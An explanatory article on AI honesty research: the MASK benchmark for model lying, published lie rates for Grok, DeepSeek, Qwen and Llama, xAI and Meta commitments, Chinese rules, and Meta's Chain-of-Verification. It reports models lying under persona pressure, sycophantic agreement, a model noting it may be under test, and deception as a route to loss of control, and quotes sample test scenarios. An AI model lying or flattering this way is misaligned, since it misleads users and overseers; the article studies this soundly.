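# Honesty promises and honesty research at Meta, xAI and the Chinese AI developers

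## What is the difference between an accurate and an honest AI model?

A language model, the kind of program that produces the answers in chatbots such as Grok or DeepSeek, is accurate if what it holds to be true matches the world. It is honest if what it tells people matches what it holds to be true. People tend to treat the two as the same in everyday speech, because a well-informed person who speaks honestly will usually also be right. The distinction matters for judging companies that promise "truth", because a developer can improve either one without changing the other.

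Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, does its AI research in its long-standing laboratory FAIR and in the newer Meta Superintelligence Labs. It released its Llama models as open weights, files that anyone can download, run and inspect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and has also traded as SpaceXAI since 2026. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Baidu, and several of them also publish open weights.

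### The vocabulary

A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported. For example, a model asked for three court rulings on dog bites might include one, with a name and date, that no court ever issued. *Factuality* is how closely a model's statements match the world. If a model writes a biography with 50 checkable claims and 45 are true, its factuality on that text is 90%. *Honesty* is how closely the statements match what the model itself holds to be true. A model that always answers "Canberra" when asked directly for the capital of Australia, but tells a customer "Sydney" because it is playing a Sydney tour guide, is dishonest in this sense.

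*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it says it is "70% sure" of are correct. A model can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example if it gets half its questions right and says it is 50% sure each time. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable users find chatbots, cites earlier work in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which suggests that models have some usable information about their own uncertainty.

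*Abstention* is saying "I don't know" instead of guessing, as when a model has no record of an obscure chemist's birthday and tells the user so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention, and compares the models to students taking a hard exam. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small the chance. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would be better only when the chance of being right was above one half. The paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, therefore calls for changing how the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards are scored, instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

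*Sycophancy* is changing an answer to agree with the user. For example, a model works out that seven times eight is 56, then changes its answer to 54 when the user insists on it. *The System Hallucination Scale* traces sycophancy to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it further on examples and rewards. Human raters supply many of those rewards, and they tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A sycophantic answer is also dishonest if the model would still tell anyone else 56.

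### Four cases

A single question, such as whether breathing asbestos fibres causes cancer, can show the difference between accuracy and honesty. The true answer is yes, and the test is what the model believes and what it tells the user.

| | The model holds that asbestos causes cancer | The model holds that asbestos is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| It tells the user what it holds | "It causes cancer." Accurate and honest | "It is harmless." Honest and wrong |
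| It tells the user the opposite | "It is harmless." Accurate and dishonest | "It causes cancer." Dishonest, and right by luck |

Accuracy here describes what the model believes, not what it tells the user. This is why, in the bottom right-hand case, the model can tell the user something true while believing the opposite. In two of the four cases, the user reads the same false sentence, "It is harmless", and cannot tell from it whether the model is mistaken or dishonest. An honest model that is wrong needs better information, but more information won't help a model that already has the fact and tells the user something else.

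xAI describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but that does not settle which of the four cases a model falls into. Truth-seeking is a goal, and a developer can pursue it sincerely and still ship a model with wrong views, or one with correct views that gives a false answer when its instructions favour one. Unlike calibration and factuality, truth-seeking also has no set procedure or number for measuring it. Testing whether a model is honest requires establishing what it holds to be true and then checking whether its answers still match that when it has an incentive to say something else.

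### How MASK tests for lying

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) benchmark for this purpose (Ren et al., 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*). It has 1,000 public questions and 500 more that Scale keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. The asbestos claim can stand in for one of its questions.

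Each question is built around a proposition, a simple claim whose truth value is known, such as *breathing asbestos fibres causes cancer*, which is true. A human contributor then writes a pressure prompt, a situation in which honesty conflicts with another goal. The system prompt (the instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's conversation) might cast the model as a salesman for a building-supplies firm with a warehouse full of old asbestos board, and tell it to keep customers confident in the stock. A customer then asks, "My brother says asbestos gives you cancer. Is that true, yes or no?" Nobody has told the model to lie, but it answers "No". This answer is its statement, S.

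Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes how to test what a model believes when no sale is at stake. The tester uses fresh conversations, with a system prompt that says only that the model is a helpful assistant, and asks three times, "Does breathing asbestos fibres cause cancer?" If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each. One might be what protection a builder needs when removing old asbestos board. The other might be a leading question, such as "Isn't the worry about asbestos mostly scaremongering?" If these answers fit the direct ones, the tester records the model's belief, B, as "yes".

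"Belief" here means only an answer that stays the same across repetitions and related questions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense. They defend their use of the term by reporting that larger models pass these consistency checks more often.

Another language model then acts as judge and converts each reply into a value for the proposition. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges yes-or-no claims and its o3-mini judges numbers. For numbers, Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the test, widens each estimate by 5% before comparing them. On 150 validation examples, the judges agreed with human annotators 86.4% of the time. Here S is "no" and B is "yes", so the program records a lie. If the salesman had said "yes", it would have recorded an honest answer, and if he had referred the customer to the technical department, an evasion.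 Comparing B with the truth gives accuracy, which MASK reports separately.

If a model's three direct answers differ, or a related answer conflicts with them, the testers conclude that it has no belief on the point and do not count its statement as a lie. The headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and Scale Labs acknowledges that it rises for models whose beliefs are unclear. A model with no consistent belief can therefore look more honest than one that knows the facts.

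The rule for deciding when a model has no belief can affect the results. Inspect Evals offers a tolerant setting, which allows an occasional unclear reply, and a strict one, which rejects the belief after a single unclear reply. Until a correction in March 2026, its code applied a stricter rule than the original. No such rule is needed for about a quarter of the questions, because the system prompt states the fact and the testers assume that the model knows it.

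### The results of March 2025

Ren and colleagues say they tested 30 models, though their full results table has 32 rows. The dishonesty rate, the share of questions on which a model contradicted its own stated belief, ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. All of these models have since had successors, so the figures don't describe the developers' latest models. The table below gives percentages for a selection of the models. The "neither" column, calculated by subtraction, covers evasive answers and cases where no belief was established.

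| Model | Lie | Honest | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.5 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 45.6 | 18.6 | 35.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.9 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (Qwen) | 25.2 | 20.3 | 54.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.4 | 15.9 | 68.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 75.6 |
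| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok lied more than twice as often because Llama evaded more questions. Llama answered honestly on only 21.6% of the questions, but about half its results were neither honest nor lies. Its accuracy was 72.1%, so it cannot have lacked a belief on very many of those questions.

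The bottom row shows the weakness in the scoring. Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest dishonesty rate, but it holds correct beliefs on fewer than a quarter of the questions. In the cases where a model either said what it believed or lied, Llama 3.2 1B lied 49% of the time and Grok 2 lied 82% of the time. Grok 2 is still the worst by this measure, but Llama 3.2 1B no longer looks good.

A single run also makes every model look more honest. Ren and colleagues gave most of the models the same pressure prompts ten times and counted a lie if the model lied at least once. The lying rate rose to 71.2% for Grok 2, 67.4% for DeepSeek V3, 61.9% for Qwen2.5 72B, 58.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and 35.8% for the small Llama model.

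Across all the models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs and, if anything, to lie more. The link with lying weakens when questions on which a model has no belief are excluded, and in the ten-run version it then disappears. The results still support the more modest claim that larger models were no more honest than small ones.

Small gaps between models' honesty scores mean little, because the same model's score varies between evaluations. The original table implies a score of 55.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. The same model scored 51.9% on Scale's private questions, with a margin of about five points either way. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which used the model as a baseline, reports a score of 53.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 varied more, scoring 57.9% in Inspect Evals' 300-question run and 51.1% on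 Scale's leaderboard.

### Why role-play complicates the scoring

In the asbestos example, the model was told it was a salesman. Many MASK prompts work this way. Anthropic, which used the benchmark to compare methods of detecting lies, describes it as creating the incentive to lie with "a role-inducing system prompt". An actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. Whether a model playing a role is lying depends on whether it treats the situation as real, and comparing S with B does not show that.

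Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a MASK question of this sort. The system prompt makes the model a secret service agent who guards classified papers under the White House and knows of an incident there. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a piece of fiction in which it described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, then assured the President that everything was secure. Under MASK's rules, that is a lie. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone.

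They also asked several Google models whether such system prompts were likely to turn up in real use. All but one, Gemma, judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts written by real users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the author of a MASK prompt probably had, "AI safety researcher" was among its most common guesses. Smith and his co-authors concede that asking about realism may make a model suspicious, and that a model might not think about realism unless asked to.

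Another difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. MASK takes the belief from one conversation and the statement from another, and assumes that the belief is the same in both. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise, and they think the prompt had changed its view of its own identity. A false answer to "which model are you?" would then be a mistake rather than a lie. With MASK's own personas, however, the model nearly always went back to identifying as Gemini when told that it could stop role-playing.

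To guard against this, MASK excludes obviously fictional prompts and prompts that might give a model a fair reason to change its mind. It also includes a follow-up test in which GPT-4o was asked, without the pressure, whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear-cut cases. That is good evidence that the model had the correct answer available when it gave the false one. It is weaker evidence of an intent to deceive, since a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that its answer was false.

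How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. Someone who wants to know whether a model schemes against its users learns little from watching it play a secret agent under the White House. But businesses do give chatbots a persona and a sales target, and a customer who asks such a chatbot about asbestos can't know that it is playing a role. For that customer, a high dishonesty rate is a fair warning, though *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent rerun of the test, rightly cautions that its prompts are adversarial and do not show how often a model lies in ordinary use. The scores also depend on which prompts are included, an issue that comes up again with xAI, which reports its own results on a modified version of MASK.

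## What have Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers promised about truth?

xAI has made truth its public purpose, Meta has written honesty into a safety policy, and the Chinese developers work under regulations that oblige them to improve accuracy. These promises differ in how far anyone can hold a company to them. A slogan such as "maximally truth-seeking" commits a company to very little, because nobody has agreed what would count as breaking it. A written policy gives outsiders something to compare with the company's conduct, though the company can rewrite it. A legal duty comes with an authority that can order changes or impose penalties.

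### The origin of "maximally truth-seeking"

In April 2023, before Grok existed, Elon Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the nature of the universe. He had formed X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023).

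Musk presented TruthGPT as a rival to ChatGPT, which he said OpenAI was training to be politically correct. Gizmodo reported that in the same interview he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie". So from the beginning, "truth" meant both knowledge of the universe and a refusal to adjust answers to what Musk regarded as liberal opinion, and an AI could have either without the other.

When xAI announced itself in July 2023, it used the scientific meaning of truth and gave its goal as understanding the true nature of the universe. It dropped the name TruthGPT and called its chatbot Grok. Musk kept using the political meaning to promote it. In March 2025 he claimed that none of xAI's large competitors was wholly committed to truth, "whether politically correct or not". When a user asked Grok whether this was accurate, it replied that the claim was partly true but exaggerated, since Anthropic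 and OpenAI also valued accuracy (International Business Times, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments*, 2025). A chatbot's opinion of its maker is weak evidence about the maker, but this correction was reasonable.

A year later, xAI promoted Grok 4.20 with screenshots of yes-or-no questions. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026), a Fox News report, quotes a company spokesperson who called the model "engineered to pursue maximum truth". Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok answered "No", ChatGPT and Claude answered "yes", and Gemini called the matter complex. Asked whether President Trump is racist, Grok answered "No" and the other three declined to give a one-word reply. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes", ChatGPT answered "no", and Claude and Gemini said the question was too nuanced.

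These questions cannot show that a model is truthful. Whether a military strike was right is a judgement about policy, and whether land was stolen depends partly on what counts as theft. MASK uses propositions known to be true or false, which excludes most questions like these. A bare "yes" or "no" also conveys complete confidence, when a calibrated model would often have reason to hedge. The screenshots do show that Grok was willing to commit itself, each time to the answer Trump's supporters would prefer.

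In June 2026 xAI put the phrase in a formal document, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2026), which describes the company's mission as understanding the universe "through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". The wording has also appeared in the system prompts that xAI writes for Grok. When the company released Grok 4.5 in July, Musk called the model "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* on the launch gives prices and benchmark comparisons in engineering and knowledge work, but no measure of truthfulness.

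### Musk's argument that truth-seeking makes AI safe

Musk has also offered truth-seeking as a way to stop an advanced AI from destroying humanity. He argues that an AI whose main aim is to understand the universe would have a reason to preserve humans, whom he finds an interesting part of it, and so would be unlikely to wipe them out. The Reuters story *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* quotes him calling this perhaps "the best path to safety". ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT* adds his comparison with chimpanzees, which humans could destroy but try to protect.

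The weak step in the argument is from finding something interesting to treating it well. Chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people hunt them and clear their forests. Scientists were interested enough in them to keep them in laboratories and infect them with hepatitis, because their similarity to humans made them useful subjects. Curiosity about a creature gives a reason to keep some specimens alive, but not to respect what the creature wants or leave it any particular share of the land.

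Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, pressed this point in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He argued that an AI might study human flourishing until it had satisfied its curiosity, then turn to something else. He pointed out that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments on rats. He also doubted that anyone knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, whether curiosity or kindness.

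The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is a more general objection. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI could know everything about human suffering and have no wish to prevent it. It could learn that people value their lives without valuing those lives itself, just as a con artist may understand his victim's hopes without caring about them. So it would not be enough for a defender of Musk to reply that an AI that seeks truth will discover human values because they are facts about the universe.

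Even if truth-seeking did make an AI safe, it would not make it honest. An intelligence service works hard to find out the truth and keeps most of it secret. On MASK, the beliefs of xAI's Grok 2 were mostly correct, yet it contradicted them more often than any other model tested, a problem that better beliefs would not have fixed.

Musk could make a stronger argument from his complaint about training an AI to lie, one that does not depend on the AI finding people interesting. If developers reward a model for saying things it does not hold to be true, they may teach it to deceive in general, and they will find it harder to learn what it is doing. Musk wrote in 2025 that "rigorous adherence to truth" was the only way to build safe AI. "Only" is too strong, since an honest AI could still do harm openly, but the argument is a sound reason for AI to be honest with users and developers.

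xAI's written policy does not depend on that either. To reduce the risk of losing control of a model, the company relies on human oversight, training against deception and sycophancy, and tests of AI agents in closed environments.

### What xAI's safety framework commits it to

xAI took its four main areas of risk from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Deception comes under loss of control. The company lists "a propensity for deceiving the user" among the behaviours it wants to measure, and promises "careful measurement" of deception and sycophancy. It also says it is working on more natural test environments, which would help with the complaint that MASK's prompts look artificial.

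xAI's framework does not use the word "honesty", and its promises on deception are hard to check. xAI does not name the benchmarks it will use to measure deception or the score a model must reach. The August 2025 version of the framework set a maximum dishonesty rate on MASK, but the June 2026 version has no such number. The company promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and describes the final decision as an overall judgement on all the evidence. Outsiders can therefore check whether xAI reports results on deception, but not whether a given result would have stopped a release.

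### What Meta's policies say about honesty

Meta never built its brand on truth in the same way. Its model cards for Llama 3 and Llama 4 list openness, inclusivity and helpfulness as the models' core values, but not honesty, and warn that the models may produce inaccurate answers. Meta's main promise in this area for Llama 4 was about politics. In its April 2025 announcement, Meta said that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of the training data available on the internet, and that it aimed to remove this bias. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

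Political balance is different from accuracy. Presenting both sides fairly is useful on questions of values, but giving both sides equal weight makes an answer worse on factual questions where the evidence points one way, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Meta measured political lean on its own set of contentious topics, so its figures do not show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

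Version 2 of Meta's safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 7 April 2026, promises a "model spec", a document describing how Meta intends its models to behave. Honesty comes first in the list of traits the spec is to cover, ahead of instruction-following and refusals. Meta also promises to test its models against the spec and publish the results. The previous version, from February 2025, contained no such commitment. Meta does not appear to have published the spec yet, so its requirements are unknown, including whether a chatbot playing a character may claim to be human.

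The framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not ordinarily apply to a model that gives people false information about a medicine. It addresses deception mainly because a deceptive model could mislead the people who test and monitor it, and so contribute to a loss of control.

In that context, once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, Meta's criteria for accepting the risk "include thresholds such as at least 40% on MASK". Meta calls this an illustrative example and says that the threshold may change. It does not say which MASK figure it means. If it means the headline honesty score, which counts evasions in the model's favour, a model could lie on up to 60% of the questions and still pass. Of the ten models in the table of March 2025 results, only Grok 2 would have failed. If Meta counts only plainly honest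 answers, none of those ten would have passed, although the best model in the full test, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have done so with about 46%.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers the model that replaced Llama in the Meta AI assistant. It gives Muse Spark a MASK honesty rate of 89.1%, close to the 90.3% of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and well above the 44.1% of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three would clear the 40% bar. The report also contains Meta's clearest statement on honesty, which it calls "a core alignment target". It defines dishonesty as knowingly creating false beliefs in users or other people, and separates this from hallucination, which may come from a lack of ability. It says that a model can mislead people without any malicious aim, by going along with a user's false premise or by defending an earlier mistake.

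The evidence for meeting this target is less complete than the headline score suggests. The report's summary table uses DeceptionBench to represent honesty, but that test measures how often a model agrees to help a user deceive somebody else. Muse Spark did so in 1.6% of cases. Refusing to write a misleading advertisement is different from telling the user the truth, which is closer to what MASK measures. Muse Spark also remarked unusually often during DeceptionBench that it might be under test, and Meta says this raises questions about how far the results generalise. On Meta's own sycophancy test, the fast version of Muse Spark wrongly went along with the user in 62.9% of cases, and Meta's assistant, which adds further safeguards to the model, did so in 50.1%. Meta chose these conversations to provoke the fault, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that the model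 can do well on MASK and still agree with users when it shouldn't.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes sections on whether the model's actions match its beliefs and whether it acknowledges earlier misbehaviour. Meta published less at the launch of its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date", acknowledged that it can give inaccurate or biased responses, and said that a full report with further safety evaluations would follow.

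### Truth as a legal duty

Neither Meta nor xAI has a general legal duty in the United States to make its chatbots accurate. State laws on chatbots that pose as people mostly concern whether the chatbot discloses that it is a machine. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order defines truth-seeking in more detail than xAI does. Models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The order applies to models that agencies buy, so it gives ordinary users of Grok or Meta AI no right to a true answer.

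The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued a broader rule, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in July 2023. It took effect that August and applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. Article 7 requires them to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data.

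The stricter draft of April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no language model could meet. Under the final text, a company can comply by making an effort to improve accuracy, even if its model still makes mistakes.

The same article first requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. It also bars them from generating content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, among other things. One of the listed values is usually translated as "integrity" or "honesty", but it describes how citizens should behave. The regulations do not separately require a model to say what it holds to be true.

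The two duties conflict when an accurate answer is politically forbidden. If a user asks how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989, improving accuracy would mean giving the estimates and explaining how uncertain they are, but the rules on political content push the provider towards a refusal or an official account.

The technical standard that supports the regulations suggests that the duty to avoid prohibited content is easier to enforce than the duty to be accurate. Published in February 2024 as TC260-003, it calls for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and another 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids every political subject would fail, and providers have to teach it acceptable answers.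 The standard also lists inaccurate content as a risk, chiefly for sensitive uses such as medical information, and describes it as content seriously at odds with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. It contains no test of whether the model believes what it says.

### Industry pledges in China and at Seoul

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed association. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and disclose more about what their models can and cannot do. None of the commitments is about whether models are honest. The closest is the one on disclosure, which covers how open the companies are about their models.

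At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, among them Meta, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Baidu did not sign. The companies promised to assess severe risks, decide what level of risk would be intolerable and publish a safety framework, which Meta and xAI later did. They also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations, but they did not promise to build honest models.

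The table below sets out the main promises.

| Who | Promise | Kind | Names honesty? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok is "maximally truth-seeking" | Slogan, now also in the company's mission | No | No agreed measure exists |
| xAI | Measure deception and sycophancy, and train against them | Written policy, 2026 | No | Only if xAI reports results; it sets no pass mark |
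| Meta | Reduce political lean in Llama 4 | Launch statement, 2025 | No | Partly; the weights are open, but Meta used its own test |
| Meta | Publish a model spec that covers honesty | Written policy, 2026 | Yes | Yes; none appears to be public yet |
| Meta | Score at least 40% on MASK, as an example | Written policy, 2026 | Through the test | Partly; the scoring rule is unclear |
| Chinese providers | Take measures to improve accuracy and reliability | Legal duty, 2023 | No | Regulators can, but the duty sets no general error rate |
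| Chinese providers | Uphold core socialist values | Legal duty, 2023 | Only as a civic virtue | Regulators can, using refusal tests |
| 17 Chinese companies | Test models for safety and disclose their limits | Industry pledge, 2024 | No | Only from what each company publishes |
| Meta, xAI, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | Publish a framework for severe risks | International pledge, 2024 | No | Yes, whether a framework exists |

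## How does Meta's Chain-of-Verification make a model check its own answer?

Meta first promised a specification covering honesty in 2026, but its researchers had been working to reduce false statements for years. In September 2023 a team at Meta AI released Chain-of-Verification, a way of prompting a model to draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer them and correct the draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024) tested the method on Meta's first Llama model and found that it removed many false statements, along with some true ones. The same model carries out every step, so the method needs no extra training or search engine, but it can only correct mistakes that the model has the knowledge to catch.

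### The four steps

The paper's main example is a request that ChatGPT had got wrong, to name some politicians born in New York City.

1. **Draft.** The model answers as it normally would. Its list begins with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, of whom only Trump was born there.
2. **Plan the checks.** The model reads the request and its draft, then writes questions that would test the draft's claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It chooses the wording itself.
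3. **Answer the questions.** The model replies that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
4. **Revise.** The model reads the request, the draft and the new answers, then writes a corrected list. Clinton and Bloomberg disappear, Trump stays, and the list continues with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who was born in the Bronx.

The researchers gave the model no facts along the way. They did put worked examples of the steps into the prompts, because the model, Llama 65B, had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions.

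### Why the model should not see its draft

A language model writes each token based on the text before it. If that text already says Bloomberg was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four ways of arranging the third step to see how much this mattered.

In the *joint* variant, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that includes the draft. The *two-step* variant answers the questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. The *factored* variant answers each question in its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers. *Factor and revise* also has the model compare each original claim with the new answer, in a further prompt, and judge whether they agree. The model then uses these judgments in the final rewrite.

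The paper illustrates factor and revise with an answer about the causes of the Mexican–American War. The draft mentioned the American annexation of Texas in 1845, and added that Mexico still considered Texas its own despite its secession in the revolution of 1835. Asked separately when Texas seceded, the model answered 1836. It had found a real error, since Texas declared independence in 1836, but instead of correcting the date, it deleted everything after the annexation, including the true statement that Mexico still claimed Texas.

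### The tests and how they score answers

Two of the tests asked the model for lists. One had 56 questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The other had 55 harder questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. For both, the researchers measured *precision*, the share of the model's answers that were correct.

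MultiSpanQA, the third test, has questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when. The researchers used 418 of these questions and gave the model no documents. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of the right answers that the model gave. F1 is high only if both are reasonably high.

The last test asked for biographies and scored them with FActScore, a measure that Dhuliawala and colleagues took from *FActScore* (2023). It breaks a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the share that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. For example, the sentence "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1816" contains three atomic facts, that she was English, that she was a mathematician and that she was born in 1816. She was born in 1815, so the sentence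 scores two out of three, or 67%. A model's overall FActScore is its average across the people it writes about, excluding anyone it declines to describe.

For these tests, another Llama model with access to reference passages did the checking. *OpenFActScore* (2025) explains that FActScore assumes every fact matters equally, that it is always clear whether the source supports a fact, and that the source never contradicts itself. A wrong birth year therefore counts as much as a false claim that someone went to prison. FActScore also measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

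### What the method gained and lost

The table shows the scores. "Examples only" means that the prompt contained worked examples of the task but no verification. A dash means that the researchers did not report that variant for that task.

| Model and method | Wikidata lists (precision) | Wikipedia categories (precision) | MultiSpanQA (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 41.3 |
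| Llama 2 70B Chat, chain of thought | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 41.1 |
| Llama 65B, examples only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Llama 65B, joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Llama 65B, two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Llama 65B, factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Llama 65B, factor and revise | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Every variant beat the plain model, and the variants that hid the draft beat the joint variant on every task. This supports the idea that a model that rereads its own error tends to repeat it. On biographies, the explicit comparison in factor and revise added nearly eight points, more than hiding the draft did.

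On MultiSpanQA, precision rose and recall went from 0.38 to 0.46, so the model was adding right answers as well as deleting wrong ones. On the other tasks it mostly deleted. The next table compares the plain model with the best variant for each task. The researchers counted the names in the lists, but the biography figures are estimates, found by multiplying the average number of facts by the FActScore.

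| Average per answer | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists (two-step) | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia categories (factored) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| Biographies (factor and revise) | about 9.3 | about 8.8 | about 7.3 | about 3.5 |

Across all 56 Wikidata questions, false names fell from about 165 to 38 and correct ones from about 33 to 21. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this loss of correct answers as relatively small, but it is more than a third. On the other two tasks the loss was much smaller, at about one correct item in twenty.

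The method also raised Llama 65B's FActScore above those of ChatGPT (58.7) and Perplexity, an assistant that searches the web (61.6). But ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 facts on average, against 12.3 for Llama with the method. By the same estimate, about 20 of ChatGPT's facts were true and 14 were false, which is more than twice as many true facts and about four times as many false ones as Llama gave. Perplexity still did better on the least-known facts, where looking things up matters most.

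Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, did worse than the older Llama 65B on every task. Adding "Let's think step by step", the usual chain-of-thought prompt, did not improve its biographies. It more than doubled the length of its Wikidata lists, mostly by adding false names, which rose from 3.93 to 8.92 per question while correct ones rose from 0.55 to 0.75. The researchers conclude that instruction training and chain of thought do not reduce hallucinations. The comparison doesn't settle this, because Llama 65B had worked examples in its prompt and Llama 2 had none.

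### Why a short question gets a better answer

On the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in the model's lists were right. When the researchers asked it a verification question about each name, it answered about 70% correctly. These percentages measure different things, since a model can put Clinton on the wrong list and still correctly say she was born in Chicago. The method is possible because the model could often have ruled out a name it had just listed.

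A plausible reason is that the two tasks draw on different associations. Clinton's biographies mention her birthplace, so the model has probably often seen the answer to a direct question. A request for New York politicians brings up people strongly linked with both politics and New York, such as Clinton, who was a senator for the state. Once the model has started a list, it also has to keep producing names.

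The phrasing of the verification questions also affected precision. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored variant had a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions and 0.16 with questions built from a fixed template. In the researchers' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question asserted, whereas an open question such as "Where was Clinton born?" contains no claim to agree with.

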